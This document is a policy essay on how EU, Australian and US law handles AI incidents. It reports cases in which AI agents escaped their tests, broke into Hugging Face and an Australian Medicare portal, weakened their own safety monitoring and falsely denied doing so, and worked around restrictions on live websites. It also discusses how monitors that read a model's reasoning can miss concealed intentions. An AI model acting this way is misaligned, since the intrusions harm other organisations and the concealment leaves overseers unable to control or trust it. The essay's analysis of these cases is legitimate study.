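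Governments could regulate the companies that host open-weight models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few people own that many, so most rent them or pay a company to run the model. Those companies could check their customers, keep logs and close accounts, which would restore some of the control that the developer gave up. The rule would catch careless criminals more often than well-funded ones, who can buy chips or use a host abroad. It would also miss models small enough to run without a host. DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the smallest of which runs on a laptop. If hosts had to read every request, organisations with confidential data, such as hospitals, would lose much of their privacy unless the rule exempted those that run models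 on their own machines.

Other proposals accept that the weights will spread and try to limit the damage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu (2026). The assessment would warn companies before they built the model into their products, though it could not stop the release. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this approach, which works against every attacker, whichever model they use. But it depends on how quickly people install repairs, and six months is too short for a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system.

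## The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put models on the market to report serious incidents, but OpenAI never intended to release the model chiefly responsible, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty covered this case. A year earlier, only the EU and China required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

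### Who knew, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent breaking its restrictions |
| 4 July | Agents cause an outage in an internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident the next day, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
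| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself but could not tell the public who was behind it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote in July that OpenAI became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to the August report, OpenAI did make the connection on 20 July, but some of its staff had seen warning signs more than seven weeks earlier. The people who handled the July outage did not understand what those signs meant. If a reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, somebody has to decide whose awareness counts.

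On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other online services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at AI companies had been pressing for more detail, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the German think tank CEP, Küsters credited the two companies for their openness but called that openness a weak foundation for a security regime, because everything the public knew depended on it.

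### The exemption for testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Without this exemption, a university or a start-up would have to follow the Act's rules for every experiment. An essay published by Huxiu points out that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Under Article 55, a company that has put a model with systemic risk on the market must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

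Küsters concluded from Articles 2(8) and 55 that the intrusion probably fell outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, agreed, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

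The Act requires some of the riskiest tests a developer runs, yet it exempts the testing stage. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has stressed that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). To measure how well a model can hack, testers usually have to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, as OpenAI did. By contrast, a drug company that tests a medicine on volunteers has reporting duties long before it sells anything.

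### The case for a duty to report

Lawyers Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch reach a different conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026). They consider the intrusion reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The involvement of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supports a duty to report. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that this model was already available in Europe. OpenAI was therefore its provider on the European market, and the exemption for testing before release did not apply to it.

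Sol played the smaller part, but its involvement may still meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The harm must still be serious. Hugging Face lost control of some servers and a limited amount of private data, which may not amount to serious harm to property, but the Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

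The research model might also be covered under the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as versions of the same model. If OpenAI built its research model from the same run as Sol, the research model would share Sol's status as a marketed model. OpenAI has described the two as comparable in scale, but that doesn't establish whether they came from the same run. If they came from separate runs, the guidelines are of little help, because they extend a developer's duties back to the start of a model's development only for models that the Act covers.

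The Commission has a broader theory, which one of its officials described anonymously to Euronews. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This is a reasonable argument for ending the exemption at the moment of escape, since an agent attacking another company is no longer only taking part in a test. But ending the exemption does not create a duty to report, because that duty applies to companies that have supplied a model to the market, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but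 the Act defines these as planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, so an escape does not count as one.

Based on the Act's text, Küsters is probably right about the research model, and Bastians and Herbosch are probably right about the incident as a whole. If OpenAI had tested the research model alone, and had built it from a separate training run, it would probably have had no duty under the Act to report the same break-in. OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

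Other laws fill only part of the gap. According to HSF Kramer, EU data protection law requires a personal data breach to be reported even if no human carried out the attack. That duty falls mainly on the organisation holding the data, which here was the victim, and the report to the privacy regulator covers the data rather than the model. In the United States, the state laws on frontier models arguably required no report either, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

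### Models that only the developer uses

A powerful model may be at work before the public knows about it because its developer is testing it. The developer's own staff may also be using it to write code or do research, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Developers may never release some models, because they gain more by using them to build the next ones.

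The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act can still cover it, because a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act would cover a model that helps the company's lawyers or programmers with their ordinary work. It would exempt a system developed and used solely for scientific research, and any testing before staff start using a system.

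Even this generous reading leaves OpenAI's July tests exempt, and it has two weak points. First, employees in San Francisco are not using a system in the Union, though Pistillo suggests that the Act may also apply if the system's output is used there. Second, only AI systems, not models, can be put into service. Article 55 requires a company to report serious incidents to the AI Office only if its model is on the market, so the Act could cover a company's internal system without requiring it to report incidents for the model inside it.

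Recital 97 of the Act narrows the gap somewhat. It says that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties do apply to some internal uses. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next product might be essential to that product. But recitals only help courts interpret a law, and a company could reasonably object to a fine based on one.

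Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus less on release and more on what developers have already built. They expect companies' internal models to be more capable than public ones, often with fewer safeguards, and think the difference may grow. Illinois has moved partway in this direction. According to the essay on Huxiu, its law covers development as well as deployment and requires annual outside audits.

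There are good reasons to exempt research, though. Developers train many experimental models, most of them harmless, and describing each one to an official would take time and create another file that could be stolen. A careless rule could also discourage thorough testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason not to look hard for risks. They suggest periodic reports for most matters, and for urgent incidents a short notice followed by a full report once the company has dealt with the problem.

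A narrower rule could require any developer above a compute threshold to report when one of its models enters a computer system without the owner's permission, whether the model is on sale, in use by staff or under test. Properly contained experiments would stay exempt. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion regardless of Sol's place in the market.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

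Two earlier incidents became public only after the one at Hugging Face. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and exchanged messages there for two months, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had by then known about it for weeks.

The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a flaw.

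A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission on the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that the Commission had confirmed receiving one but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki. Both refer to the same warning from the Commission, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have matched a genuine report to the wrong incident. Outsiders currently cannot establish whether OpenAI filed a report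 on the wiki. The Commission could clear this up by publishing a list of the incident reports it receives, with the date and a one-line description of each.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported the worst of the three cases and, according to Euractiv, neither of the others. That reading is defensible, because the Act does not require reports of every strange thing an agent does, and nobody has shown that the wiki's owners or readers suffered measurable harm. But the facts about RubyGems are disputed, which is when an outside investigation would be most useful.

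### Deadlines that depend on harm

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" sets no number of days, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The report on the Hugging Face intrusion was due by 25 July if the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, or by 24 July if they ran from the alert on 19 July. They cannot have run from what an OpenAI team saw in May, because the deadline would then have passed before the break-in happened. Those early signs may have warranted a separate report.

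The signs in May and the messages on the wiki are hard to fit into this scheme. Each deadline is tied to a type of harm, so there is no clear deadline for reporting a model that does something its developer never intended but causes no measurable harm. The company has to report quickly only after it decides that the event was serious. As Arnold and Llerena say of the American laws, officials often need a report to judge how serious an incident was, so seriousness is a poor condition for requiring one.

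They would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and security failures. That requirement would have covered the wiki. But it is vague as a legal test, and a cautious company might report hundreds of trivial events to an office with a few dozen evaluators. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators refine the list as they learn which reports are useful. Officials could also collect minor cases monthly, much as NHTSA does with less serious crashes involving automated driving systems.

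Better reporting deadlines don't help if the developer doesn't notice what its agents are doing. Outsiders discovered both the wiki and RubyGems incidents. The Commission does at least state on its reporting form that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies to keep quiet.

### The AI Office's questions

The intrusion took place about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office first used them later that month, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Virkkunen said some developers had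 received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

By mid-October, the AI Office had reviewed what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their own incidents, decided it was not enough, and sent both companies requests for information. The request to Anthropic concerned a recent model that had entered the systems of three other organisations without permission. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, Axios reported.

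The requests partly avoid the dispute over the testing exemption. Both companies sell models in Europe and must assess the risks of those models and maintain adequate security for them. Officials can ask how the companies do this. A company that keeps failing to contain its research models will find it harder to argue that its security is adequate. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete answers, whether or not the incident was reportable.

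On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss loss of control over models, people's ability to monitor them, and AI that improves itself. According to Euronews, the experts worried that many incidents may go unreported, and that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. By late November the Commission had not announced a finding against either company.

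The question about monitoring may prove the most important. Developers increasingly supervise agents by having another program read the agents' written reasoning (the chain of thought). Küsters cites research in which models disclosed their cheating less than 20% of the time in most cases, and other work suggesting that training can teach a model to leave its real intentions out of its reasoning. But in the Hugging Face case, some of the agents had written that their actions were illegitimate. Those remarks were hard to find among an enormous number of harmless ones.

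Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks, and agents seriously misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one harmless task in every 1,000. The share of its alerts that are real is then

95 ÷ (95 + 999,900 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

Staff would have to dismiss about ten false alarms for every real one, and would start to miss the real ones. If newer models reveal their intentions half as often, the monitor would catch only about 48 of the 100, and the share of alerts that are real would fall below 5%. A regulator who asks whether a company monitors its agents should therefore also ask what both error rates are and how long staff take to act on an alert.

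### The companies' own lists

OpenAI began publishing more after the wiki and RubyGems reports. On 16 September it announced a new internal procedure for disclosing what it calls misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) and described further cases. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The cases include the intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal.

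Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reported that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Because no one outside the company had been harmed, the Code of Practice would set no obvious deadline for reporting either case, even though safety monitoring is meant to catch this kind of behavior.

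Anthropic published a similar account on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a small model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

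Outsiders can learn a good deal from the lists about the kinds of things that go wrong, but the lists are a poor basis for comparing the two companies. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more cases than one that doesn't, so a long list may be a sign of care. A count also means little without the number of tasks the agents performed, and each company decided what belonged on its own list. If politicians or customers punish whoever publishes most, companies will probably publish shorter lists.

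### Investigators on the aviation model

Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents without assigning blame, on test flights as well as in certified aircraft. A similar body for AI could have investigated whether or not the model was on the market. It could have secured OpenAI's logs in July, interviewed the team that saw the first signs in May, and decided for itself what to publish.

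OpenAI invited outside reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike helped to check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research carried out their own assessment of the models' behaviour. This was considerably better than a purely internal review, but it depended on OpenAI's agreement, which the next developer may not give, whereas Britain's inspectors of self-driving car incidents will not need a company's agreement.

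Copying aviation raises practical problems. Investigators would still depend on a duty to report, because AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed the activity on the wiki for months. Investigators would also have to choose which cases to take, and Küsters himself doubts whether the AI Office has the mandate or the resources for such work.

Investigating AI incidents across borders is also difficult. When an airliner crashes abroad, a treaty settles which country leads the investigation and gives the countries that built and registered the aircraft a right to take part. No such treaty exists for AI, and an American developer's records are mostly in the United States. The EU could make cooperation a condition of selling models in Europe, but that would not bind a company that sold none there. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act already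 lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, and such an agreement would be a modest start.

Publishing findings is also riskier than in aviation. A report on a faulty rudder is of little use to a criminal, but a detailed account of how agents broke into a company might help people repeat the attack on firms that have not yet fixed their software. Investigators could delay publishing those details, as security researchers routinely do.

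An AI investigator would also have to work faster than an aviation one. Air accident investigations often take a year or more, while OpenAI published its full report 36 days after admitting its part and was by then preparing a more capable model. An investigator that took a year would be explaining the behaviour of a model nobody used any more. When a danger is urgent, aviation investigators issue interim recommendations within weeks. An AI investigator would have to rely on these far more and accept that some of its early conclusions would turn out to be wrong.

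## The Medicare portal intrusion

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told Services Australia in September. In November the Australian government promised a reporting law and a new regulator, and said it would consider a new criminal offence. The case also raises the question of who is legally responsible when an AI agent does something nobody told it to do.

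### Who knew what, and when

The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for looking up Medicare figures, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read some of the site's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

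On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion after searching billions of past agent runs |
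| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw is real |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion |

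OpenAI's email came 83 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 days the company did not know what its agent had done, and for the other 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. In the meantime, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second period. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, for example, would have required OpenAI to send the email by 15 August.

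The government then took nine days to pass the news to the Prime Minister's office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the official procedures worked for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents like this one. Staff were unsure how novel it was, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

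### The apology

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion about two weeks after the email and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government announced its rapid review on 24 September. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

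Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again on 6 October before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but had learned that it was better to give a partial warning early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

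The most useful fact for Services Australia was that its server had a flaw, and OpenAI could report that without knowing why the agent had exploited the flaw. Waiting for more facts can still be sensible, since an incomplete warning may send investigators in the wrong direction.

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day looking for more cases. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none.

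### What the government has promised

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published the recommendations that day but held back the full report, which Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the three that matter most for AI companies:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It would cover misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions.
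- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports, including reports of near misses. One option is to protect companies that come forward, on the model of Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information that a hacked organisation volunteers.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law. They might include penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

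Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Companies would have to keep their models secure during development and after release, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to allow independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

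None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not announced a reporting deadline, the size of the penalties or the wording of any offence. Albanese promised compulsory reporting, which goes further than the recommendation to "consider" it. He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

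The planned penalties could discourage the reports that the government wants. A company that cared only about fines would report an incident if

R < q × C

where R is the penalty for an incident it reports, C is the penalty for one it conceals, and q is the chance that someone else discovers it. If Services Australia had only a 5% chance of finding the intrusion by itself, the penalty for concealment would have to be more than 20 times the penalty for a reported incident. Even then, a company could avoid learning about incidents by not searching its logs, so the law would also need to require a search.

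### Computer crime and failure to prevent

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by intentionally accessing restricted data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, so a court cannot convict it. A company can commit the offence, but prosecutors must prove its intent and knowledge, for example by showing that its managers authorised the crime or that its corporate culture encouraged it.

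Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to enter the portal, and the company did not learn of the intrusion until August. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI tacitly permitted intrusions by giving agents internet access without the usual safeguards. They could add that an OpenAI team had seen another agent break its restrictions in late May. But ignoring a warning is more like carelessness than permission. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking", which is true, but a human hacker has the intent that the offence requires. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the intrusion.

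A failure-to-prevent offence is meant to solve this problem. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company's managers knew about the bribe, but they must prove that somebody committed bribery. A direct copy of this law would not work for AI agents, because an agent cannot commit the underlying crime.

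The review's version avoids the difficulty by referring to a model that engages in "harmful conduct" instead of one that commits a crime. The company would be guilty if it had developed the model and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. In the Medicare case, a court might ask whether OpenAI should have kept agents that lacked safeguards off the open internet, or set up an alarm for attempts to run commands on other people's servers.

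The draft wording leaves at least one hard case unresolved. If someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer is still "responsible for developing" the model. Parliament would have to decide whether publishing the weights was itself a failure to take reasonable steps.

### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require intent. Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk, and that this caused a loss for which courts award compensation. Causation should be fairly easy to prove, since OpenAI's own records show what the agent did.

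Foreseeability is less of an obstacle for a claimant than it looks, because the claimant generally has to show only that the company could have foreseen harm of the same general kind. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would attack this website, and the makers of Matthias's adaptive lift could offer the same kind of excuse, but the number of runs makes it much easier to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

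Suppose each run independently has a one in 20 million chance of ending in an intrusion. A developer could not predict which run would end in one, but it would have a 99.3% chance of at least one intrusion over 100 million runs, by the same arithmetic as for clean test records. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs. The company may not have known in June that the risk was this high, though it had the warning from late May. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no large developer can plausibly call such behaviour unforeseeable.

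The bigger obstacle to a claim is that the loss seems to have been purely financial. The agent apparently took no patient records and broke nothing, so the agency mainly lost staff time investigating and repairing the site. Courts are often reluctant to compensate for financial loss when nobody has been injured and no property damaged. OpenAI could also argue that the agency had to repair the flaw anyway. A hospital that had to cancel operations because an agent shut down its computers would have a much stronger claim.

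OpenAI's 29 days of silence might support a separate claim if a criminal had used the flaw during that time. But courts seldom require people to warn strangers about a danger they did not create, and the flaw existed before the agent found it.

### Agency law

In law, an "agent" is a person with authority to act for someone else (the principal). The agent's acts within that authority bind the principal. Employers are similarly liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employer had forbidden the conduct. Software is not a legal person, so it can be neither an agent in this sense nor an employee. In 2024, in a case about a priest, Australia's High Court refused to extend employers' liability to wrongs committed by people who are not employees.

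If a court compared the AI agent to an employee, that would help Services Australia in one respect. Employers can usually avoid liability when employees were pursuing their own purposes, but OpenAI's agent was doing its assigned research, though by an improper method. However, an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and courts do not attribute a guilty or careless state of mind to software.

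Courts can instead treat the software as the company's tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Treating an AI agent as a tool therefore prevents a company from blaming the agent, but the victim may still have to prove that the company was at fault.

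### Strict liability and product liability

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they were not at fault. English common law has long applied it to keepers of wild animals, and American courts apply a similar rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. An AI agent resembles a wild animal in that its keeper profits from something that care cannot make fully predictable. But neither rule clearly covers software, and in 1994 Australia's High Court made its rule on the escape of dangerous things part of negligence law, so a legislature would probably have to create strict liability for AI agents.

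Such a rule would spare victims from arguing over whether the harm was foreseeable and the precautions reasonable. It would also give developers a reason to invent precautions that no court would have thought to require. The main objection is that a careful developer would pay as much for an accident as a careless one. The rule would do little for Services Australia, which would still need to show a loss that the law compensates.

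Product liability is a form of strict liability for defective goods. Australian consumer law counts software as goods, but it applies to goods that a company has supplied, and OpenAI used this agent only internally. The law also mainly compensates people who are injured or whose household property is damaged, which excludes a government agency with a compromised server.

### The EU's two liability directives

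The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Suppose a family buys an AI agent in 2027 to organise the files on its home computer, and the agent corrupts ten years of photographs. The family can claim the cost of recovering them, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. It must prove that the photographs were damaged, that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning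 after sale.

The family could hardly prove a defect by examining a neural network, so the directive makes proof easier in two ways. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then disprove it. A company that controls a product's updates also cannot avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale.

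These rules would not help a European agency in the position of Services Australia. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. A company also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so an agent that escapes from an internal test is outside the directive. The AI Act has a similar exemption for testing.

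A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have made it easier for people and businesses to claim compensation from companies at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

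The intrusions of 2026 have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute listed several members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act allows officials to fine companies but does not itself give victims a right to compensation.

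The withdrawn directive would have filled only part of this gap. Its presumption of causation would have helped most when several companies' software interacted and nobody could tell which caused the harm. In a case like the Medicare intrusion, where the cause is known, the claimant would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault. A new proposal would be more useful if it defined the care developers must take during internal tests.

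### Whether existing law is enough

Four British regulators have started from existing law. They oversee competition, financial services, data protection and communications, and work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how this law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual users. Their letter to ministers of 16 November, published by DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that sell these agents.

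The best argument for this approach is that a company should not escape its duties by automating them. The approach works well when a regulated firm sells a service to a known customer, but Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer, and OpenAI was not selling the agent.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) takes the opposing view that existing law leaves essential gaps, especially for model developers. Developers are hard to hold responsible partly because another company often deploys the agent. Each company can then blame the other, and the victim may not be able to get the records that would show who is right.

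The Medicare intrusion should have been a relatively easy case. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, it had the records, and it admitted what had happened. But prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, and the agency would struggle to show a loss that courts compensate. These difficulties support new law, mainly a duty to report and to take precautions. A right to compensation matters less when the damage is minor, as it was here.

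Liability matters more in the United States, where the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. If they are right, the threat of a lawsuit will give developers little reason to be careful. The inquiries by California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission do not by themselves compensate anyone.

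### A victim in one country and a developer in another

No treaty specifies whom an AI company must tell when its agent breaks into a foreign government's computers. OpenAI reported the intrusion to an inbox meant for tips from the public. A single national contact point, staffed day and night, would have saved much of the nine days that the news took to reach the Prime Minister's office. Its staff could also agree with the company on when to announce an incident. The released messages show Australian officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before they were ready.

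Australia's computer crime laws can apply to acts abroad that have results in Australia, and its courts can hear claims over damage suffered there. Investigators would still need OpenAI's cooperation or American help to get records held in the United States. Californian courts generally enforce foreign judgments that award compensation, but not foreign fines or penalties. So if OpenAI refused to pay a fine to the planned regulator, Australia would have to collect it from the company's assets in Australia.

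Access to the Australian market is therefore likely to be the government's main leverage. The planned standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI also has a stake in a large data centre planned for Sydney, which still needed state approval in September. The rapid review recommended encouraging frontier developers to do more research and training in Australia, partly to increase the government's influence over them.

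Using this leverage could provoke retaliation from the Trump administration, which already objects to Australia's rules for social media companies. It also doesn't work against a developer with no business in Australia, whose agents can reach an Australian website just as easily. Only the developer's home government could reliably compel such a company to report an intrusion or pay for it. The review's terms of reference mention work on common international standards for reporting incidents, but countries may be slow to agree. Australia and more than 20 other countries have called for AI to remain under human direction and control, but neither the United States nor China has joined them, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.
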